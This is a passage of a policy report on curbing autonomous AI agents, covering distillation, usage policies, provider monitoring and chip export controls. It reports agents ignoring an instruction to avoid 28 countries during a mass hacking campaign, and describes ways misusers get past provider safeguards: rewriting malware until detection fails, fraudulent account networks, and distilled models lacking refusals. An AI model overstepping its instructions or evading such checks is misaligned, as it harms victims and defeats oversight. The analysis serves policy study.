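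American companies and Chinese developers both have an interest in the answer, because the companies want protection from cheaper rivals and the developers want credit for their own work. Toner, who has less at stake, thinks distillation helps Chinese developers somewhat but is unlikely to be the main factor. She points out that their scientists are innovative and that American companies also lose secrets through hacking and departing employees.

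The number of exchanges does not measure how much a company gained from them. LIMO showed that training on a few well-chosen examples can improve a model a lot, so DeepSeek might have gained more from 150,000 exchanges than another company did from millions. Many of the exchanges could also have been useless or never used.

The events of November are more informative. Better defences slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, but Z.ai had no trouble releasing GLM-5.4, which suggests that distillation matters but doesn't account for nearly all of their progress. Published methods such as GRPO also work without a closed model as the teacher. Distillation probably saves followers a good deal of time and money on post-training, especially for agents, but most of them could probably reach the same abilities more slowly without it. A proper test would train the same base model with and without a closed model's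 outputs, using equal compute, but no company accused of distillation has published one.

### What distillation cannot transfer

Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, as Toner explains, but the developer still has to build or obtain a base model and fit the distilled examples into a larger training process. Distillation also does not give the developer the teacher model's weights. Someone who stole those weights would have the whole model at once, including abilities that nobody had thought to ask about.

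Distillation doesn't supply the chips needed to train a model. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's V4 was significantly late because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's processors, then returned to Nvidia's. If Anthropic's account is correct, DeepSeek had already distilled Claude by then, but it still needed Nvidia's chips.

The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student, so the laboratory that built the teacher cannot make the student refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help people do dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything.

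Distillation also cannot give a student model an ability that its teacher lacks. Huang and colleagues warn of this limit, and add that researchers who rely on distillation may lose the habit of inventing methods themselves. A developer that depended entirely on distillation would always have to wait for the leader's next release, and could not distil models that the leader kept to itself. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public.

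Distillation gives cautious laboratories some influence over how fast agents spread. If they stopped offering models trained to act, imitators would lose their best source of new examples of long, autonomous work. Selling the same models as chatbots would not cut off this source, because a customer could run them in a loop and record what they did. A system like Bengio's Scientist AI, which only estimates probabilities, would produce no such records. But a developer could ask it for the probability that each of an agent's attempts succeeded, and use the answers as rewards.

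## Can usage policies stop customers from building agents on closed models?

A developer that cannot train or distil a good model can still rent one. The owners of the best closed models decide who may use them and for what, through usage policies that every customer accepts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not use these policies to stop customers from building agents. They forbid certain harmful uses and sell customers what they need to build agents. If they banned agents that run for a long time without supervision, they could enforce the ban in their own products but would often fail to notice when a customer's software broke it.

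### What the companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all forbid malicious hacking, fraud, the sexual abuse of children and support for terrorism. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid weapons development. OpenAI's revised rules took effect on 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates Anthropic's revision to 12 November.

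Both companies also restrict the use of their models to train others. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. OpenAI's more detailed rule covers models meant to replace its own. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training tasks for such a model, grade its attempts or select its training examples, even if somebody else trains it. They may still build agents on OpenAI's models.

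Anthropic restricts customers by country too. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

### What they allow

None of the three policies limits how long an agent may run or how many steps it may take. Anthropic makes customers responsible for whatever their agents do. Its guidance, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, lists forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance, phishing and overwhelming servers with traffic. OpenAI has similar rules for users of its ChatGPT agent.

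The companies require human involvement in some decisions. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, employment and medicine without human review. Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously damage people's rights in similar areas. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review such decisions but allows exceptions when the result is wholly favourable, so an agent may, for example, pay an insurance claim by itself but not reject one.

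An agent that repairs the online shop's double-charging bug overnight probably breaks none of these rules. If it also decided which customers could buy on credit, a person would have to check its decisions.

Even with dangerous machinery, Anthropic does not require a person to approve each action. A robot may act directly on Claude's outputs if a qualified person can watch it and stop it at any time, and if something other than the model enforces limits on its speed, force and so on.

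All three companies make money from customers' agents. Anthropic offers the Agent SDK, a software package for building them, and its *Usage Policy Update* (2025) says that the company's models power many of the leading coding agents. Google sells models through a service now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*. OpenAI tells customers how to run its Codex agent from a script instead of an interactive screen. A general limit on autonomy would hurt all of these products.

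### What a provider can see

When a customer runs an agent on a closed model, the provider sees only the requests that the customer's software sends to the model. These usually list the available tools and include the results of earlier steps, but they do not show the computer that carried out those steps or the person who started the job. A request to find the code that checks passwords can look the same whether the customer wants to repair a login page or break into it.

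*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes limits on what Anthropic can see of the agents customers build on its API. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it runs the product, but it has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same run of an agent. It therefore examined 998,481 tool calls (requests by the model to use a tool) individually. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent thefts of data were tests.

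Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The true figure is probably lower, because when staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as involving nobody but sometimes wrong when it labeled one as involving a person. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

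Patterns across many requests can reveal misuse that a single request does not. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like a distillation campaign. A person who runs one agent from one account produces no such pattern.

### Classifiers and account bans

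Providers use classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps API customers' prompts and outputs for 55 days, and staff may review a project that repeatedly looks suspicious. Google can then contact the customer, limit or suspend access, or close the account. Classifiers can recognise a request for ransomware fairly easily, but they have more trouble with a harmful project in which every step looks like ordinary programming.

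Classifiers also flag many innocent customers when violations are rare. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 breaks a rule, and that a classifier catches 99% of offenders but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Among a million customers, it would flag 990 offenders and 9,990 innocent people. The provider would have to pay people to investigate nearly 11,000 cases or accept many wrongful bans.

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026 update). Customers made 398,000 appeals in those last six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These totals cover every kind of violation and do not show how many involved agents. They also count accounts rather than people, and one reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts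 at once.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. But Anthropic rated 56% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the second half of the period, up from 33% in the first.

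The most lasting sign of the most dangerous attackers was the scaffold, software they built to let the model link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human input. The number of hacking techniques an attacker used predicted little about how dangerous they were, and whether they used Claude Code, the API or the chat window did not predict it at all. But a customer's scaffold runs on the customer's own computers, outside the provider's control.

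Investigators can still learn a lot once they find a suspicious account. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking spy whose agents checked whether security products had detected the spy's malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Investigators identified more than 20 target organisations, but by then the spy had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data.

Other operations also did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. After one break-in at a software company, attackers used agents for nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. These cases show that Anthropic can catch sophisticated users of agents, but outsiders cannot calculate what share it catches because its reports omit the cases it missed.

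### Checking who the customer is

OpenAI began checking the identity of some API customers in April 2025. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that the company was verifying organisations, not each person using their accounts. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now says the company may request documents and images including business records, government identity documents and selfies. One person can verify only one account or organisation. A customer who fails the check can keep using the access they already had.

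Anthropic has introduced similar identity checks for some uses of Claude, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. These checks make it harder for a banned customer to return and easier for the police to find a criminal. But they do not reveal what an agent is doing, and they fail when somebody steals a verified customer's credentials. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

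Regional bans are also hard to enforce, because the address, payment details and internet connection that a provider checks may belong to a reseller. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its customers' requests to Claude from China, where Anthropic does not sell its services.

Governments can impose regional bans too. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all non-American users from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company halted access (Good Morning America, *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model*, 2026). Lawfare reports that the models returned on 1 July. To exclude only foreigners, a provider would have to know every user's nationality, which an ordinary account does not establish.

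Anthropic also limits how other companies' agent software can connect to Claude. Its *Legal and compliance* prohibits outside developers from letting people sign in to their products with a Claude subscription or sending users' requests through one. Developers have to use API keys, which are generally billed by use. This could make a constantly running agent more expensive, and it gives Anthropic a paying customer to hold responsible. But developers can still build the agent, and Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong together.

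### Selling different customers different abilities

Providers can also reserve dangerous abilities for customers they trust. In its announcement, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

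OpenAI has a similar programme for cybersecurity called Daybreak, with two levels of access, Blue and Red. An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Blue customers get fewer refusals from some models, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red access. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, an organisation needs separate approval and must connect from an approved internet address. OpenAI can still block an approved customer's request or send it to another model.

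The early evidence for access tiers is encouraging. Anthropic's September report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all of it except one distillation case involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. However, Fable had been on general sale only since June, and Anthropic may have missed some cases. Access tiers also do not restrict autonomy, so a Fable customer can leave an agent running all night if it does nothing the safeguards block.

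### Could a provider enforce a one-hour limit?

Suppose a laboratory banned agents that run for more than an hour without human approval. The table shows which parts of the rule the laboratory could enforce.

| Task | In the provider's own product | In a customer's software |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an agent | Yes | Often, from the tools in its requests |
| Link its requests into one run | Yes | Not reliably |
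| Measure how long the run lasts | Yes | Only after linking the requests |
| Confirm that a person approved it | Partly, by recording a click | No, because the software could send the approval |
| Stop the agent | Yes | Yes, by refusing more requests |

A provider could link some requests because many scaffolds resend the same growing conversation. But scaffolds also shorten long conversations and divide work among several agents for ordinary reasons. CyberScoop describes an attacker's system in which a lead agent assigned work to other agents and kept its memory of the campaign between sessions. It is unclear whether this activity should count as one run or dozens.

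Counting requests would be easier, but the provider would learn much less from it. An agent that sends a request every 20 seconds sends 180 an hour. A shop's customer-service chatbot sends just as many if 60 people each ask it three questions in an hour, so a limit low enough to stop the agent would also stop the chatbot.

Time is a poor measure of what an agent can do, because a faster model gets more done in an hour. An agent that checks the shop's orders for one minute every morning could also run for years without breaking the rule.

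The limit would have affected few people who used Claude Code interactively in early 2026. Half of Claude's turns, the work between a user's instruction and the next stop, lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only about one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. Automatic approval has since become the default on several plans, so long runs may be more common now.

Anthropic opposes rules that require people to approve every action. It found that new users let Claude work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that many of them had stopped approving each step and instead watched and intervened when needed, and that compulsory approvals could add friction without making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest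 in that conclusion, but its data support it for programmers who stay at their desks. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight cannot interrupt it, whereas a rule requiring hourly approval would at least require them to be there.

A provider could ask to inspect the code of a customer's scaffold. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a way to score an agent's autonomy from this code without running the agent. However, the customer would have to hand the code over and could change it afterwards. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring. Inspecting every customer's code would be very expensive, but it would be more practical to inspect only the small number who want the most capable models.

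The provider could enforce the limit most reliably by closing the API and selling the model only inside its own products. It could then time every session and require the user to respond each hour. But it would lose every customer that builds software on the model, including those whose software is harmless.

### What happens to customers who are turned away

Banning a customer stops an agent only if the agent depends on the provider's model. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, apparently for the state intelligence service. The Next Web reports that the system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. To prevent such cases, a provider has to notice them while the customer is still writing the software.

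Other customers can move to a rival provider. If five providers each had an 80% chance of detecting and refusing a particular customer, and their decisions were independent, the customer would still get past at least one of them 67% of the time. Anthropic shares information about abusers with other laboratories and cloud companies, which should reduce that figure. Because customers can switch providers, an industry-wide limit on autonomy would work better than one company's limit.

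Resellers weaken the rules further because they can mix many customers' requests together. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, and since November OpenAI has required approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. Both companies therefore have clear grounds to close a reseller's accounts, but only if they can find those accounts.

A customer can avoid usage policies by downloading an open-weight model, but must then pay for chips or hosting and accept a model that is some months behind closed models and less reliable on long tasks. A determined criminal or a government would face only a delay and an expense. Someone who was only curious might give up when a model refuses or a website requires a passport, although nobody has measured how often that happens.

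Enforcing usage policies also gives providers evidence of misuse. Because Anthropic monitored its customers, it could give the authorities and other companies details of the Russian spy's methods and targets. If the spy had run an open-weight model on private machines, no provider would have had records of the activity.

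## How far can chip export controls limit which states train agents?

A government that no AI company will serve can still download open weights, follow published training methods and train its own agent, as long as it has the chips. Chips are the easiest ingredient for other governments to withhold. Anyone can copy weights or a research paper for almost nothing, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Large training runs also need thousands of chips working together, and it is hard to assemble that many in secret.

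Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's supply of chips. These controls require a licence to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The latest rule, from November 2026, could slow Chinese developers considerably. But the controls mostly restrict training new base models and running very large numbers of agents. A state that only wants to turn an existing open model into an agent and run a few copies needs so few chips that the controls barely hinder it.

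### The rules up to mid-2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips based on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China that calculated as fast as its best product, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used H800s to train R1's base model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the data exchange criterion in a second rule, in force from 17 November 2023, so the H800 needed a licence too.

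In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control chips worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing rules. It also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

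The United States then loosened its controls on China. Officials had refused licences for advanced chips by default. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for certain chips, which made sales of Nvidia's H200 possible. Under the rule, a seller could send China no more than half as many units of a product as it shipped to American customers, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

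Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences, and that Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese chips, withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were another problem. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is based elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole. The abandoned diffusion rule probably caused some of the confusion, because it had restated older guidance and nobody was sure which parts still applied.

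### Renting chips abroad

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from using chips that somebody else owned in another country. The bureau had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data instead of using a network, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

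An analyst told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power by late 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had projected that this capacity would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

The November rule is meant to stop that growth. According to the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it covers data centres anywhere outside the United States that supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes. It took effect on publication, on 19 November, and data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Two news reports differ from this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce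 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says it took effect immediately on 16 November.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. The new rule formally cancels the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

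"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share work, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running thousands of separate agents.

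### Megaspeed and the chips that got through

Some restricted chips end up inside China. The best-known investigation is into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. It allegedly spent about $2 billion on AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware. US officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China. Until November, companies could generally rent out the chips legally but needed a licence to ship them into China.

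According to a timeline published by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By 17 November 2026, the two departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed, but they had charged seventeen people in six other or related investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars.

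Politics may have slowed the response. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce issued the November rule, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

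Nobody knows exactly how many chips have evaded export controls. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, often hidden inside much larger contracts.

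The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the true scale is far larger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is about a million H100s.

Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server first. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China therefore appears as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The value of servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Some of these are ordinary, unrestricted servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests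 they are AI servers. The value visible in public statistics for 2026 is at least $11 billion.

The $11 billion figure is inferred from prices, and SemiAnalysis sells the more detailed data behind its estimates. The C4ADS figures cover only what investigators could trace. The criminal cases support the view that smuggling is a business worth billions, but they don't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

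Leaks are hard to stop because officials mostly enforce the rules when a company sells or ships a chip, and they rely on what buyers declare. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in South-East Asia to pass inspections and then moved the chips elsewhere. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

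### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

After four years of controls, the best Chinese open-weight models are only about four to ten months behind the best closed models. That gap is weak evidence of what tight controls would do, because Chinese developers could rent about a million H100s' worth of computing abroad and may have obtained a similar amount through smuggling.

Chip supplies were already tightening before the November rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners had to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers and that a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

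Suppliers then went further than the rule required. Some sellers of Nvidia chips told smaller cloud companies that they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The rule would allow such a company to rent out several hundred H100s without a licence. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that was going to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

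Chinese companies expect delays. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that reduced access to chips "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its plans for data centres. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the company, reports that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

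If the time between releases depended only on computing power, a company that lost the average 30% would take 1.4 times as long, or about eight and a half months instead of six. On the same assumption, Moonshot's forecast of at least twelve months implies losing at least half of the computing power it uses. That is plausible for a start-up, because Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, larger rivals with their own data centres in China.

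Longer gaps between Moonshot's releases would leave everyone who relies on its weights further behind the frontier. If each new model is five months behind at release and the frontier keeps moving, these users would be eight months behind on average with releases every six months, and eleven months behind with releases every twelve months. Other developers' releases would reduce this effect, but several of those developers have lost access to the same data centres.

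These are forecasts, some from anonymous sources, made within days of the rule taking effect. The US government may grant licences, and some data centres may ignore the rule. Whether Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is delayed will be an early test, though the company's trouble with distillation will make it hard to tell how much of any delay the chip rule caused.

### Which uses of chips do the controls catch?

Training a base model, training it further to act as an agent, running a few agents and running millions require very different numbers of chips. The table compares published examples with the limit in the November rule. The H800, H100 and H200 are equally fast by the rule's measure, so the table counts them equally. It also assumes that Alibaba's machines each held eight similar chips.

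| Use | Example | Chips | Share of the November limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a base model | DeepSeek's base model for R1 | 2,048 H800s | 270% |
| Post-training | Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 | about 1,536 | about 200% |
| Post-training | DeepSeek's R1 | 512 H800s | 68% |
| Post-training | Arctic-SWE, 4 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 2% |
| Running a few agents | Kimi K3 | 16 H200s | 2% |
| Running a million agents | Kimi K3, 100 agents per 16 chips | 160,000 H200s | 21,000% |

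The limit applies only to rented computing, and anyone who imports restricted chips into China needs a licence even for one. But the table also gives a rough idea of how hard each activity would be with smuggled chips, because sixteen chips are much easier to hide than two thousand.

The controls have most effect on training base models. DeepSeek's run was well over the limit, and a model competitive in late 2026 would need far more computing. A developer could still do a good deal with fewer chips by training for longer. On 760 H100s, DeepSeek's run would have taken about 146 days instead of 54, assuming the same amount of chip time was enough.

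The controls restrict only the largest post-training runs. The run that trained R1 to reason would have stayed below the limit, as would every university project whose chips are listed in this report's earlier comparison of training costs. A state with a good open base model can therefore train it into an agent without coming near the limit. Distillation further reduces the computing power this stage needs.

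Running a few agents is almost impossible to prevent. C4ADS traced 56 chips to Chinese universities and research institutes. If all were as capable as H200s, they would be enough to run three copies of K3. Russia and Iran, which fall under the same rule, lack the industry to make such chips, but either could plausibly obtain the sixteen needed to run one copy.

Running millions of agents is much harder. The last row of the table assumes that two eight-chip machines can serve 100 agents at once, though the real figure would depend on the model and the work. At $3 per chip an hour, a million agents would cost about $480,000 an hour, or more than $4 billion a year. Few governments could pay for that, and even fewer could also hide it, but China could do both with what it already has. On the same assumption, the overseas computing available to Chinese companies before the rule could have run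 about six million agents. Losing it would reduce the number China can run, but China could still run a million.

If other countries stopped publishing strong base models, the controls would restrict Russia and Iran far more than they do now.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), this lets more developers afford to reach any given level of ability (the access effect) and lets each developer reach a higher level with the computing power it already has (the performance effect). Developers with the most chips can use the same improvements, so they will probably continue to reach new abilities first.

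Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. DeepSeek's 2,048-chip run took place in late 2024. A year later, an equally good model would need 1,024 chips for the same length of time, and after two years it would need 512. A run that was nearly three times over the limit in 2024 would fit under it by the end of 2026. By then, a leader with 100,000 chips could do what would have taken 400,000 in 2024.

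Faster chips do not weaken this limit, because it measures processing performance, so fewer of them fit under it. The government could keep up with better algorithms by lowering the limit. If the computing needed halved each year, the limit would have to fall from 760 H100s to 380 after one year and 190 after two. It would then apply to more and more ordinary businesses and research groups, and inspectors would have many more data centres to check.

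Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available, for example by building defences while only the largest developers have those abilities. By this reasoning, export controls can delay a state from reaching a given level of ability but cannot prevent it permanently.

### Can China make its own?

China's ability to replace foreign chips will determine how long the delay lasts. Chinese manufacturers would have to replace Nvidia's chips, which made up 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to the analyst interviewed by Kok and colleagues. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is already working at 98% of capacity. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

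Chinese chips also have quality problems. Huawei's processors have improved, but at the end of 2025 their software was still less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek had to abandon its attempt to train V4 on them. These weaknesses probably matter less for running agents than for training a large model, since a slow chip delays only the agents that run on it. China could therefore run agents on its own chips and save its Nvidia chips for training.

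The November rule is meant to stop Chinese chip designers from getting around SMIC's limits by ordering from factories abroad. Those factories now have fewer ways to show that a chip made for such a designer does not need a licence. Some members of Congress also want to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Controls on chipmaking machines could last longer than controls on chips, because processors are much easier to smuggle than a machine the size of a bus that needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

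### The case against controls

Critics argue that controls give China a stronger reason to become self-sufficient. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China has learned it "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". The orders that Nvidia loses also give Chinese chipmakers revenue they can spend on improving their products.

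But China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before November, and it held back H200s even when Washington was willing to allow them. SMIC's factories are nearly full, so a stronger motive will not produce many more chips in the next year or two. The argument is much better over ten years, because new factories could be running by then. Someone who thinks the dangerous period will be short has less reason to worry about it than someone who expects it to last for decades.

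Controls can also reduce the United States' leverage. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia depends on an operator who can cut it off and on American suppliers who can put pressure on that operator. If the company moves its work to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, nobody in Washington can switch them off or easily find out what it is training. The November rule gives up some of this leverage to immediately reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies. The leverage mattered only if Washington was prepared to use it, and Trump's explanation of the delay over Megaspeed suggests that it sometimes was not.

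Chips that Chinese developers cannot use will generally go to developers in other countries, who may also want to build agents. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rent for a B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though one month's prices could have moved for other reasons.

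The rule restricts chip exports but not what anyone trains with the chips. It is meant to address the threat of weapons, spying and disinformation from hostile states, so it treats a Chinese laboratory working on a harmless predictor the same as one building an autonomous agent. Companies in the United States, Britain or France can train whatever agents they like on as many chips as they can buy. Most of the world's strongest agents come from American companies, and limiting those agents would require domestic law or an agreement between states.

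## Would a follower's agent be dangerous if the leaders hold stronger systems?

Chip controls, usage policies and defences against distillation mostly slow followers down, so any unrestricted agent that someone builds will probably be weaker than one the leading laboratories could build. The objection's last premise is that one such agent would still be enough to cause serious harm.

Serious harm here means damage that society can recover from, even if it ruins businesses or kills people, such as a wave of break-ins at schools and hospitals. A catastrophe would kill an enormous number of people or be impossible to reverse, as a permanent loss of control over AI would be.

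A weaker agent can already do serious harm. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack widely used print-management software on 31 August 2026. The agents started with an empty workspace and made their first break-in less than four hours later, using two flaws made public four days earlier. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents also ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

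One willing builder is enough to cause harm on that scale, however strong the leaders' systems are. It is less clear whether those systems could stop a follower's agent from doing something far worse. Cybersecurity is the best place to look for an answer, because attackers and defenders have both used AI there long enough to produce evidence.

### The case for trusting the leaders' head start

Open-weight models are several months behind closed ones. A leader could use those months to find the flaws that a follower's agent would later exploit, and software makers could fix them before the follower catches up. Stronger models could also be used to monitor networks for weaker agents and help stop them. AISI describes the lag as a chance for organisations with access to the best closed models to act before the same hacking abilities spread without safeguards.

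In the longer term, AI might favour defenders even more. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how networks could repair themselves, with each organisation's agents finding and fixing flaws in the software it runs without waiting for the maker.

Anthropic has made the largest public attempt to use a head start in this way. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had judged too good at hacking for general release. Mythos had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic called the programme a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders.

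Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mythos also helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

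Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Somebody normally has to confirm that a flaw is real before reporting it. By October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

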